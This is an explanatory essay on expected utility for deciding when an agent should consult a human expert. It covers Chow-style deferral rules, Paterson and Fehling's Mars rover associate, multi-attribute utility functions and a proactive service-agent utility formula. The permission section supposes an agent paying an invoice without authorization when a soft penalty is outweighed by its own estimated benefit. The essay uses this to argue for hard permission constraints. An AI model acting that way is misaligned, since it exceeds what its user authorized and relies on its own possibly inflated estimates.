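# When an Agent Should Consult a Human Expert: Expected Utility with Competing Objectives

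## The choice between acting alone and consulting an expert

Software that works on a person's behalf regularly has to choose between acting on its own judgement and asking someone who knows more. A program that reads medical scans can report its finding or pass the scan to a radiologist. A workshop robot told to put a bolt in a tray, with three kinds of bolt in stock, can guess which kind is meant or ask. Asking usually makes a mistake less likely, but it takes time, often money, and the attention of a person who has other things to do. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when the consequences are uncertain, would estimate how well each option is likely to turn out, taking into account the time, money and attention that asking requires, and choose the better one.

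The agent is the system that chooses between acting alone and consulting an expert. The user is the person whose objectives the agent serves, and the expert is the human whom the agent may consult. The user can also be the expert, as when an assistant program checks with its owner before booking a flight, because nobody knows more about what the owner wants. In other cases the expert is someone else, such as a radiologist. An objective is one thing the user cares about, such as time, money or safety. Each objective has its own scale, such as minutes, dollars or the chance of an injury.

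### Utility and expected utility

To compare options that differ on several objectives, the agent needs a common measure. A utility function provides one by giving every possible outcome a single number, which is higher for outcomes the user prefers. Building such a function from several objectives takes some work, so for now we assume the agent has one.

The agent rarely knows which outcome will follow from an option. It has a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world, and from these it can work out how likely each outcome is under each option. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities:

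EU(option) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the option × utility of the outcome)

The rule of maximum expected utility is to choose the option for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility calculation with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Walking dry with an umbrella has utility 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry without an umbrella has utility 10. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. An agent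 therefore needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank.

The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which option has the highest expected utility.

Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper may not. An agent that counted only expected ducats would buy the ticket for both. It would also ask for help too seldom when a mistake could ruin its user. Utility need not be selfish either, since a user may care about the safety of strangers as much as about anything else.

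Philosophers have defended the rule of maximizing expected utility in two main ways. Some argue that following it leads to good results over a long run of decisions. Others prove representation theorems, which show that if a person's preferences among uncertain prospects meet certain consistency conditions, that person chooses as though maximizing expected utility. The long-run argument applies fairly well to an agent that makes thousands of decisions a week about whether to consult an expert, but it gives less support when one error could prevent any later decisions. People's choices often depart from the rule, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves open whether they ought to follow it. An agent's designer needs to know how the agent ought to choose.

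### The simplest rule for consulting

Suppose a question has one right answer. The agent gets it right with probability p if it acts alone. The expert gets it right with probability a, and if the agent consults the expert, it does what the expert says. A wrong answer lowers the user's utility by L, while a right answer leaves it unchanged. Asking lowers utility by c, whether or not the expert is right.

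If the agent acts alone, it errs with probability 1 − p, so the expected utility of acting is −(1 − p)L. If it consults, the expert errs with probability 1 − a and the agent pays c in any case, so the expected utility of consulting is −(1 − a)L − c. Consulting is the better option when

−(1 − a)L − c > −(1 − p)L

which rearranges to

(a − p)L > c

The left side is the reduction in the chance of error multiplied by the utility an error would lose. The right side is the utility given up to get that reduction.

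Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is right 90% of the time and the expert 98%, and that asking reduces utility by 5. If an error reduces utility by L = 100, acting alone loses 10 on average, while consulting loses 2 from the expert's errors and 5 from asking, or 7 in total, so the agent should consult. If L = 50, acting alone loses 5 and consulting loses 1 + 5 = 6, so the agent should act alone. The two options have equal expected loss at L = 62.5, where the expert's lower error rate saves 0.08 × 62.5 = 5, the same amount that asking loses.

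The agent is 90% sure in both cases, and only the stakes differ. So no single confidence threshold for asking applies in every case. Solving the inequality for p shows that the agent should ask when p < a − c/L. In the illustration, this means asking below 93% confidence when an error loses 100 units of utility and below 88% when it loses 50. The threshold depends on c and L only through their ratio, as it must if the unit of utility is arbitrary. If c is at least as large as L, even an infallible expert is not worth consulting.

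The rule has a long history in statistics. In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to classify. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give a general version, in which the classifier hands an input to the expert if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert. When every error carries a loss of L and a right answer carries none, the expected losses are (1 − p)L for the classifier and (1 − a)L for the expert, so the difference is again (a − p)L. The general version also covers errors of unequal size. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the same principle to robots that may execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and replaces the single L with a table of penalties set by the operator. In Derner's main table,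 the penalty is 1 for an unneeded question about a clear instruction, 4 for refusing that instruction, and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one.

Both p and a vary from question to question, but designers easily forget that a does. A common shortcut is to consult whenever the agent's own confidence falls below a fixed level. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) examined this shortcut for a small model that can pass questions to a larger, more expensive one. The algebra is the same as with a human expert. The researchers prove that the best policy compares the two models' chances of being right, and that the small model's confidence alone is enough if the larger model is equally reliable on every question. The shortcut can fail badly when the second opinion comes from a specialist.

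For example, again with c = 5 and L = 100, an agent might ask whenever its confidence is below 0.70. On one question, the agent is right with probability 0.60 and the expert, working outside their field, with probability 0.55. The agent asks, even though the expert is more likely to be wrong. On another question, the agent is right with probability 0.85 and the expert, now working in their field, with probability 0.99. The agent doesn't ask, even though asking would reduce the expected loss from errors by 14, which is more than c. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a related waste on questions whose recorded answers are partly random. The agent's confidence is rightly low on these questions, but the expert can do no better than chance either.

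The agent must also estimate p fairly accurately. If it reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, it will ask too rarely even if it applies the inequality correctly. The agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right is called calibration, and researchers have to measure it before they test the rule on language models. For example, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares each model's calibrated chance of being right with the expert's accuracy minus the costs, and uses the result as the standard for judging when the model asks.

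### Paterson and Fehling's associate system

Under the simple rule, the agent either keeps its own answer or adopts the expert's. Often, though, the expert supplies information rather than a final answer, such as a reading of a photograph, and the agent must combine it with what it already knows before acting. Paterson and Fehling (1992) modeled this kind of consultation in *Decision Methods for Adaptive Task-Sharing in Associate Systems*.

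The name "associate" came from military aviation. According to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009), the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the US Air Force ran the Pilot's Associate programme from 1986 through 1992 to analyse an aircraft's systems and surroundings and give the pilot recommendations in real time. Paterson and Fehling place associate systems between two older types of software, those that start and finish tasks without a human and those that give advice and leave every action to a person. An associate moves along this range as the situation requires. They contrast it with the rule-based expert systems of the period, whose designers fixed the program's role in advance and built in the concerns of the specialist who supplied the rules, even where the user's concerns differed.

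In this account, the associate normally consults its user, so the user is also the expert. The associate compares consulting with not consulting, using a utility function that expresses the user's preferences over "multiple, possibly competing, task objectives", and chooses the option with the higher expected utility. The drawbacks of consulting include what the human loses by being interrupted and what the machine loses by waiting.

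The model is an influence diagram, a chart of a decision problem whose nodes stand for quantities and whose arrows show dependences. Single circles are uncertain quantities, and double circles are quantities fully determined by their inputs. Squares are decisions, and an octagon holds the utility. An arrow into a decision, however, means that the agent will know the quantity at the arrow's tail by the time it decides. In the general diagram, each node can stand for a group of variables.

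The diagram begins with World, the true and uncertain state of the environment, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent has its own imperfect observations, AssocObs, when it makes the first decision, Consult. If it consults, it also receives the human's observations, HumanObs. These are also imperfect and may be based on a direct view of the world, the agent's data, or both. A fixed procedure then combines the available observations into Situation, the agent's understanding of what it faces. Situation is drawn as a double circle because the same observations always produce the same understanding.

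The agent uses that picture to make the second decision, Action. The action and the true state of the world determine both the Outcome and ActCost, the cost of carrying out the action. Consulting adds ConsCost, the consultation cost, which can also depend on the state of the world. The user's utility function combines the Outcome and both costs into one number, Value, shown as the octagon.

Two of these nodes make up the agent's whole model of consultation. HumanObs represents what the human is likely to contribute, and ConsCost represents the cost of finding out. Paterson and Fehling warn that filling in HumanObs is a large job. The designer needs the conditional probability of each possible human report given each possible state of the world. The simple rule used the single number a in place of all these probabilities.

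An agent can benefit from consulting an expert who is less accurate than itself. In an invented example, one of three routes is best, and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An expert names the best route 45% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. If the agent compared only accuracy, it would consider the expert worthless, because its own first choice is right 50% of the time. But if it weighs the expert's opinion against its own belief, it switches to the second route when the expert names that one. When the expert names the third, the agent stays with the first because it considers the third too unlikely. It then picks the best route about 54% of the time, and should consult the expert if that gain is worth more than what it loses by asking.

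### Why consulting and acting are one decision

Paterson and Fehling call their model an "integrated dual decision problem," in which an agent decides whether to consult the human before acting and what action to take. The agent cannot make these decisions separately, because the value of the human's answer depends on what the agent will do with it, and the best action depends on whether the agent has an answer.

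A standard textbook example makes the dependence plain. In Poole and Mackworth's *Sequential Decisions*, an agent may receive a report that people are leaving a building and must decide whether to call the fire department. Calling costs 200, and failing to call when there is a fire costs 5,000. Before deciding, the agent can check for smoke at a cost of 20. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose for illustration that the chance of fire is 3% and that smoke is a certain sign of it. The possible plans then have these expected costs:

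| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do not check, do not call | 150 |
| Do not check, call | 200 |
| Check, never call | 170 |
| Check, always call | 220 |
| Check, call only on seeing smoke | 26 |

Checking wastes 20 under two of the three plans that include it, but under the third it cuts the expected loss from 150 to 26. The agent therefore can't decide whether to check until it has settled what it would do if it saw smoke and if it saw none. Asking a human works the same way, so an agent that will take the same action whatever the expert replies should not ask.

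The agent therefore chooses a policy, a plan that fixes what to do in every contingency. The number of policies grows quickly. In the textbook's full version, where the agent can also use the report, there are 4 ways to decide about checking and 256 ways to decide about calling, which makes 1,024 policies for a problem with two yes-or-no decisions. The usual method avoids listing them all by working backwards. It finds the best action for each state of knowledge the agent might have at the last decision, records the value of that action, and uses these values to work out the decision before it. Applied to Paterson and Fehling's diagram, the method finds the best Action for every possible Situation, with and without the human's observations, and then compares the two branches of Consult.

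### The Mars rover

Paterson and Fehling worked the model out for a Mars mission that existed only as a design, in which several small rovers explore the surface. A program called the Mars Rover Manager's Associate runs on a communications satellite orbiting the planet. It plans for the whole fleet and links the rovers to a human rover manager at mission control on Earth. The rovers' radioisotope generators turn heat from decaying material into electricity for 2 to 5 years. They cannot be switched off to save power, so a rover uses up its working life even while standing still.

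An agent that sends a question to Earth must wait 10 to 45 minutes for the signal's round trip, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, plus the time people at mission control need to study what they receive. The analysis time is harder to predict than the signal time.

In the scenario, a rover crossing a clear plain comes to the edge of a field of rocks. The satellite maps are too coarse to show the field's exact depth and width or the size of the rocks. The rover can roll or step over small rocks at nearly full speed, but it must pick its way slowly between large ones. The associate must choose how wide a detour to make, from none to a path right around the field. The rover can photograph the field and process the image itself, which gives a better estimate of rock size than the maps do, though the image-recognition software of the time was limited. Alternatively, the associate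 can send the image to Earth for the rover manager to interpret.

The parts of the general diagram correspond to the scenario roughly as follows.

| General diagram | Rover scenario |
|---|---|
| World | Rocks, depth and width of the field, traction, positions of the planets |
| Agent's observations | The software's reading of the image |
| Consult | Whether to send the image to Earth |
| Human's observations | The rover manager's reading of the image |
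| Situation | Estimated size of the rocks |
| Action | How wide a detour to make |
| Outcome and action cost | Distance and speed over the plain and through the field |
| Consultation cost | Signal delay plus time for human analysis |
| Value | Total time to reach the destination |

The gain and the loss are both measured in time, so they can be compared directly. Sending the image is worthwhile if a better choice of detour will save, on average, more minutes than the rover loses waiting for the reply. When the planets are close, a modest improvement may justify asking. With a delay of 45 minutes plus analysis, asking would make sense only if the software's own reading were poor or the possible detours differed greatly in length.

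Before solving the model, Paterson and Fehling ran a sensitivity analysis to find out which uncertainties mattered. For each combination of decisions, they varied one quantity across its range, held the others at their standard values, and recorded how much the total time changed. They then ranked the quantities by their share of the total variance and plotted them as a tornado diagram, a set of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. The associate can treat the quantities at the bottom as known, for example by leaving uncertain only the top ones that together account for 95% of the variance. This makes the problem smaller, which is useful when the calculation itself takes time. The procedure will miss two quantities that matter only in combination, because it varies one at a time.

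The rocks ranked highest, and both the software and the rover manager can learn about them from the image. If traction had ranked highest instead, even an excellent expert could have done little to improve the choice of detour by reading a photograph. The width of the field also ranked high, but no one can read it from the image. Paterson and Fehling suggest that the associate might then consider a third option, waiting for the mapping satellite's next pass to get a better estimate of the width. The analysis therefore helps in deciding whom or what to consult, as well as whether to consult at all.

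Paterson and Fehling solved the model with several sets of numerical inputs. The resulting policies either sent the image to Earth or left the associate to decide alone, depending on the associate's prior beliefs about the terrain and on how well it and the human could each interpret images. This is the behaviour one would hope for, but the paper reports it in a single sentence, with no probabilities, no delay at which the choice switched, and no comparison with an associate that always asks or never does. The data on human performance did not exist yet either, and would have to come from tests with rover managers that they describe. The scenario shows that designers can set up and solve the consultation decision in this form, but not how much time a real rover would have saved.

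The scenario is also simpler than the theory. Paterson and Fehling define utility over competing objectives and say that the main conflict in a real mission would be between keeping the rovers safe and gathering scientific knowledge, but their worked example scores only total time. A route that saves twenty minutes but has a one-in-fifty chance of wrecking the rover is therefore scored only on the time saved, unless someone has first decided how many minutes a rover is worth.

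## Combining several objectives into one utility function

Most agents have to weigh one objective against another. The rover's associate would have to weigh minutes against the chance of losing a rover, a program that books travel has to weigh money against time, and a program that sends messages has to weigh speed against the chance of embarrassing its user. Multi-attribute utility theory is the branch of decision theory that deals with such tradeoffs. An attribute is an objective together with the scale used to measure it.

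An analyst who follows the theory lists the user's objectives, chooses a measure for each, and finds out how the user's utility changes with each measure. The analyst then asks further questions to test whether the user's attitude to one objective depends on the others, and after that to set the weights. A formula combines the results into one number.

The best outcome under consideration has a utility of 1, and the worst has a utility of 0. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) defines the utility of any outcome in between by finding a gamble between the best and the worst that the user would consider exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the probability of getting the best outcome in that gamble. For example, if the user is indifferent between the outcome and a 70% chance of the best with a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. This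 definition works for any number of objectives. When only a few outcomes are possible, the analyst can ask the user about each one. But six objectives with five levels each make 15,625 outcomes, which is too many to ask about individually, so the rest of the theory aims to reduce the number of questions.

### Objectives, measures and curves

The list of objectives should contain only what the user cares about for its own sake. Abbas gives the example of a house buyer who cares about the view and the total cost. Maintenance is part of the total cost, so a buyer who also lists maintenance counts it twice, unless the buyer also takes pride in low maintenance. Similarly, a designer who lists delay, waiting time and user frustration as three drawbacks of asking an expert may count the same lost half hour three times, which would make the agent ask too rarely.

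Some objectives are hard to measure directly. *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, Panchal's lecture slides on Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, describes a fire department choosing between policies for dispatching its equipment. The department wants to reduce deaths, injuries, property damage and anxiety, but it can measure only when its equipment arrives. The analysis therefore uses five stand-in measures, the arrival times of the first three engines and the first two ladder trucks. Stand-ins can mislead. The number of questions an agent asks is an easy measure of the burden on its user, but one question that requires the user to find a document may be more of a burden than ten quick ones.

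Next comes a utility curve for each measure, which the analyst finds by offering gambles on that measure alone. For the first ladder truck, Panchal sets the utility of an immediate arrival at 0 and of a 20-minute wait at −1. The fire official then names the certain arrival time that would be as good as an even chance of 1 minute or 7 minutes. The official's answer is 4.5 minutes. The gamble averages 4 minutes, so the official would accept an extra half minute to avoid the risk of a long wait. Panchal assumes an exponential curve, and the answer fixes its shape:

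u(t) = 0.0998 × (1 − e^(0.12t))

On this curve, the first ten minutes of waiting reduce utility by about 0.23 and the next ten by about 0.77. An agent that considered only the average wait would give both ten-minute periods the same weight.

### Testing for independence

The curve is useful only if it keeps its shape when the other objectives change. It does so if the objective is utility independent of the others, meaning that the user's preferences among gambles on that objective stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. In Panchal's test, the analyst tells an official that the second ladder truck will arrive in 6 minutes, then asks what certain arrival time for the first truck is as good as an even chance of 1 minute or 5. The analyst then repeats the question with the second truck arriving in 8 minutes. If the official gives a different time, the curve for the first truck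 depends on when the second arrives, so a single curve can't represent the official's preferences about the first truck.

Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, proved what follows when two objectives are utility independent of each other. Let u(x, y) be the utility of having the first objective at level x and the second at level y, and let it equal 0 when both are at their worst levels, x₀ and y₀. Under utility independence, a change in y can stretch or shift the curve for x but cannot otherwise alter it, so for some function f

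u(x, y) = f(y) u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

The same reasoning with the objectives swapped gives, for some function g,

u(x, y) = g(x) u(x₀, y) + u(x, y₀)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

(f(y) − 1) / u(x₀, y) = (g(x) − 1) / u(x, y₀)

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal a constant, K. Then g(x) = 1 + K u(x, y₀), and putting this into the second equation gives

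u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + K u(x, y₀) u(x₀, y)

So the analyst needs only two curves, each with the other objective at its worst, and one constant for how the objectives interact.

For more than two objectives, let u₁, u₂ and so on be the separate curves, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The weight kᵢ is the utility of having objective i at its best and every other objective at its worst. If every group of objectives is utility independent of the rest, the overall utility U satisfies Keeney's multiplicative formula:

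1 + KU = (1 + K k₁u₁)(1 + K k₂u₂) … (1 + K kₙuₙ)

Six objectives form 62 such groups, but the analyst doesn't have to test them all. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives conditions that require only as many assumptions as there are objectives. Each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two objectives or gambles on one, so a user can reasonably judge whether it holds.

The constant K needs no question of its own. When every objective is at its best, U and all the curves equal 1, so K must satisfy 1 + K = (1 + K k₁)(1 + K k₂) … (1 + K kₙ). With two objectives this gives K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂). If the weights add up to 1, K is 0 and the formula reduces to the additive form:

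U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

This weighted sum, which most people would write down first, is correct only under a stricter condition called additive independence. The condition holds when the user's preferences among gambles depend only on the probability distribution for each objective, not on which levels of the objectives occur together.

Two lotteries test for it. Lottery A gives an even chance of both objectives at their best or both at their worst. Lottery B always gives one objective at its best and the other at its worst, with an even chance of either arrangement. Each objective has a 50% chance of being at its best in both lotteries, so a user with additive utility must find them equally good. The multiplicative formula allows a preference. A scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 whatever the weights, while B scores (k₁ + k₂) / 2. With invented weights, the results are:

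| Weights | K | Lottery A | Lottery B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | about −0.56 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |

When K is positive, the objectives are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is also good. For example, a report for a meeting needs to be both correct and on time. Suppose a report with only one of these qualities has a utility of 0.1. An agent can write the report alone, on time but with a 20% chance of being correct. Or it can wait for an expert who has a 50% chance of replying in time, and if no reply comes, the report will be both late and wrong. A weighted sum with weights of 0.5 wrongly favors writing alone, giving it 0.6 against 0.5 for waiting. Under the user's real preferences, writing alone has an expected utility of only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, while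 waiting still has 0.5.

When K is negative, the objectives are substitutes, and doing well on either one makes up for much of what the other lacks. The fire department is a strong example. In Panchal's final formula, the worst ladder times alone lower utility by 0.24 and the worst engine times alone lower it by 0.16, but both together lower it by 1, which is much more than the 0.4 sum of the separate losses.

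A user who trades one objective for another at a fixed rate can still fail the additive test. Suppose two objectives are each worth the same sum of money to a user who dislikes financial risk. One sum might have utility 0.6 and both together 1, which produces the bottom row of the table. The user prefers lottery B because it guarantees one of the two sums. Dyer (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)*, stresses this distinction between measuring preferences among certain outcomes and among risky ones. An agent that is uncertain about the results of its actions therefore needs more than a table of exchange rates between objectives.

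Even the multiplicative formula fails for some users. Abbas describes a cancer patient choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy who considers an outcome the worst possible if either quality of life or spending money is at its minimum. The patient is neutral about financial risk in perfect health but averse to it in any worse state. The curve for money changes shape with health, so the analyst has to find out how. Abbas says the simple formulas are popular because they are easy to construct, which is a reason to run the tests before using them.

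### Setting the weights

One way to find the weight kᵢ is to apply its definition. The analyst asks the user to compare a guaranteed outcome, with objective i at its best and every other objective at its worst, with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes overall. The weight is the probability of the best outcome at which the user is indifferent between the two options. This comparison can be hard to make because few people have experienced an outcome that is perfect in one respect and terrible in every other.

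Questions about trade-offs between realistic outcomes are often easier to answer. Panchal's fire official is indifferent between ladder trucks arriving after 3 and 8 minutes and trucks arriving after 4 and 5.7 minutes. The official also finds 2 and 6 minutes as good as 3 and 4.2. Each answer sets the utilities of two outcomes equal, so with the curves already known, there are two equations and two unknowns. Solving them gives a weight of 0.66 for the first truck and 0.19 for the second, which leaves 0.15 for the interaction term. Because the scale runs from 0 down to −1, each weight measures what the department loses when that truck alone is at its worst. The analyst should then ask a few more questions than the equations require, since answers that contradict the fitted formula show that a curve, a weight or an independence assumption is wrong.

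The same approach can express the loss of a rover in minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rover manager would accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a rover to save 20 minutes. If every minute counts equally, a rover is worth 200,000 minutes, or about 139 days. The route with a 1-in-50 chance of wrecking the rover would then save 20 minutes but lose 4,000 on average.

An objective's weight depends on the range of outcomes it covers. In another invented example, a travel agent program serves a user who values an hour at $50, with straight utility curves and additive utility. The available trips differ by up to 2 hours and up to $100. The full ranges of time and price are each worth $100, so each weight is 0.5. The next week, the trips still differ by up to 2 hours but by up to $900 in price. The user still values an hour at $50, so the weights should now be 0.1 for time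 and 0.9 for price. If the designer keeps both at 0.5, the program will pay up to $450 to save an hour.

A user who says that safety is twice as important as cost has not yet given the agent a weight, because the agent also needs to know how much safety is being compared with how much cost. A designer can avoid this problem by setting a range for each objective at the start, wide enough to cover every decision the agent is likely to face, and keeping those ranges fixed. The weights affect both what the agent should do alone and whether it should consult an expert, since they determine how much a mistake matters compared with the delay of asking.

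### The Mexico City airport

Analysts have used the method on decisions far larger than whether to consult an expert. *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) describes a study for Mexico's Ministry of Public Works, which had to choose a strategy for developing the capital's airport facilities for the rest of the century. The strategies differed on six objectives: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and travel time to the airport. The measures for these objectives had to reflect effects over many years. The analysis included probability distributions and a utility function over all six.

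The study shows that analysts can combine objectives as different as safety and social disruption in one utility function for a real client. It doesn't show that the function led to a better airport, which would be hard to establish for any decision made once. The ministry had time for long interviews about a single choice, but an agent may decide whether to consult someone many times a day. Its designer has to ask the questions in advance and reuse the answers, so the agent's decisions depend heavily on whether the ranges and independence assumptions still hold in cases the interviews didn't cover.

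### Scoring each outcome before averaging

For each option, the agent must score every possible outcome with the utility function and then average the scores. If it instead scores the option's average delay, cost and number of errors, it may favour a different option. The two methods always agree when utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum in which each objective's curve is a straight line.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give an example with two objectives, where the utility of an outcome is the product of its two amounts. One action has an even chance of producing (3, 0) or (0, 3), and the other produces (1, 1) for certain. Leaving out the discounting in the original, the results are:

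| | Gamble between (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (1, 1) for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the average outcome | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Average of the utilities | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | 1 |

If the agent averages the outcomes before computing utility, the gamble looks more than twice as good, but the average outcome of (1.5, 1.5) cannot happen. Every outcome the gamble can produce has zero utility because one objective is always at zero.

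For a single decision, the agent should average the utilities of the possible outcomes, as the rule of maximum expected utility requires. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who will go through a treatment only once and has no use for the average result across many patients. It contrasts this with a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use, speed and delay. Roijers and colleagues similarly argue that applying the utility function to the average outcome makes sense when the same user faces the choice many times and the results accumulate, but not when each run serves a different person.

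Expected utility can also handle the accumulating case if the agent treats the accumulated totals as the outcome. Suppose the same user faces the choice in the example twice and cares about the product of the two totals. Gambling both times gives (6, 0), (3, 3) or (0, 6), with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its expected utility is 4.5, compared with 4 for taking the certain option twice. Over 100 choices, the expected utility is 22,275 for always gambling and 10,000 for always taking the certain option. The agent still calculates the utility of each possible outcome before averaging, and the only change is that an outcome now covers the whole series of choices instead of one.

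Choosing the period over which to score exposure is not always easy. Mertens and colleagues simulated three workers of different skill who shared three toxic tasks over a 30-day month. When the researchers scored each day separately, the program mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. When they scored each worker's total for the month, the program moved workers between tasks so that everyone's total stayed near the limit, though some exceeded the daily limit at times. When they scored average monthly totals, it protected two workers at the expense of the least experienced one. Each version used a different learning method, so the scoring may not explain all of the difference. But harm can depend on both a single day's dose and the month's total, so a utility function should include both.

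### A utility formula for service agents

Designers of agents based on language models face the same choices about objectives and weights. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, survey agents that can offer help before anyone gives them an instruction. At each moment such an agent can stay silent, ask, assist with a suggestion or draft, or act. The survey proposes this utility for one step:

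utility = task benefit + β × long-term benefit − λ_I × interruption − λ_Q × questioning − λ_E × execution error − λ_P × privacy loss

The long-term benefit counts only if the user endorses it. Execution error includes what it takes to undo a wrong action. The coefficients β and λ convert different units to one scale, so each λ is the utility lost per unit rather than a weight for the objective's full range. Multiplying λ by that range gives the utility lost between the objective's best level and its worst. Tang and colleagues want designers to fix the coefficients in advance or report each term separately. They also warn against automatically maximizing trust, engagement or the share of suggestions that users accept, because these are only signs of how well the agent is doing.

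Suppose an agent notices that an invoice is due today, and all amounts are in units of utility. Paying it immediately has a benefit of 10, but a 10% chance of losing 60 by paying the wrong account. The expected loss is 6, which leaves an expected utility of 4. Asking first has the same benefit, minus 1 for the interruption, 2 for the questioning and 0.5 for the errors that remain, which leaves 6.5. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, so the agent should ask.

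The formula is additive, so the earlier points about additive independence apply to it. A question during a phone call may be far more annoying than the separate annoyances of the question and the interruption combined. A privacy leak caused by a wrong action may be worse than the sum of the two losses. Tang and colleagues offer the formula as part of a common language for comparing systems and do not assume that existing agents solve the full problem. The formula is therefore best read as a checklist of what to include, and whether those terms can simply be added still has to be tested for a given user.

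### Permission as a hard constraint

Tang and colleagues deliberately left permission out of the formula, arguing that authorization "cannot be only a soft penalty that sufficiently large utility can offset." In the invoice example, suppose the designer subtracts 50 whenever the agent pays without permission. This is more than enough to stop it from paying an ordinary invoice. But if a missed payment would cost the user 100 and the user is asleep, paying scores 100 − 6 − 50 = 44 and waiting scores 0, so the agent pays. A larger penalty only raises the benefit at which this happens, and the agent itself estimates the benefit. An agent that overestimates the benefit of acting will therefore exceed its authority most often where its overestimate is largest.

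They place hard constraints alongside the utility function. The agent keeps a record of what the user has authorized, including the purpose, the permitted actions and the expiry date. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter this record. The agent may not infer permission from the user's behaviour, however probable that permission seems. Before comparing utilities, the agent removes every action the record does not allow. Staying silent is always permitted, and the agent may be allowed to ask for permission even when it is not allowed to act.

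A second constraint guards against severe harm by removing any action for which the probability of a loss greater than some limit H exceeds a small number ε. The designer can also set budgets for the total interruption, questioning or privacy loss over time. The agent then maximizes expected utility within these limits. Roijers and colleagues explain that when constraints have this priority, a plan that breaks one is worse than any plan that meets them all.

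The constraint on permission can leave the user worse off, by 100 in the invoice example. The user can prevent this by authorizing small payments in advance, which is better than leaving the agent to guess, but no one will foresee every case. Whether the constraint is worth such losses depends on how much the user trusts the agent's estimates, and there is a good case for keeping it when the agent can move money or delete files.

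The case for a hard limit on severe harm is less clear-cut. The agent can look up whether it has permission, but it can only estimate the probability of harm, and almost any action has some tiny chance of causing severe harm. A limit of zero would therefore forbid nearly everything. Any limit above zero treats similar risks very differently if they fall on either side of it. With ε at one in a thousand, the agent may take a risk of 0.9 in a thousand for a trivial benefit but must refuse a risk of 1.1 in a thousand that would probably save a life. The limit also works only if the agent's probabilities are well calibrated. So it makes sense to keep ordinary errors in the utility function, as Tang and colleagues do, and to use the severe-harm limit as a backstop. The budgets are even less strict. To solve the problem, Tang and colleagues turn each budget into a penalty for each unit used and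 subtract it from the utility, so in practice a budget acts much like another weight.

### Objectives that resist comparison

A more basic objection is that some objectives have no common scale. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but block a beautiful view. The planner may be unable to put a number on the lost beauty, and a committee whose members want different things may find it even harder. The method rests on Abbas's rules, which require the user to be able to rank any two outcomes and to name a probability that makes a gamble exactly as good as a given outcome. If the user can do neither for the view and the train, there is no weight for the analyst to discover.

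One reply is that people make such choices anyway. Whether the city builds the line or preserves the view, its decision implies some value for the view, which economists could estimate from the fall in nearby house prices. This reply is strongest when choices are repeated. A user who pays $100 to save an hour on Monday but refuses to pay $10 to save an hour on Tuesday could have saved an hour for $90 less by doing the reverse. But a single decision about a view does not show that a rate of exchange existed beforehand, and house prices measure what buyers will pay, which may not be what the planner cares about.

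Roijers and colleagues have a better reply, which doesn't require the user to state any weights. The agent discards every option that no set of weights would make the best, then shows the user the rest to choose from. They point out that choosing among actual alternatives can be much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs, and that decision analysts usually present alternatives before asking about preferences.

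Unless the user's preferences have passed the test for additive independence, the agent should discard an option only when another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose three options give (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Under a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1, the balanced option scores 1, and at least one of the others always scores 1.5 or more. An agent that assumed additive utility would therefore discard the balanced option before the user saw it, even though it is the best of the three for a user whose utility is the product of the two amounts.

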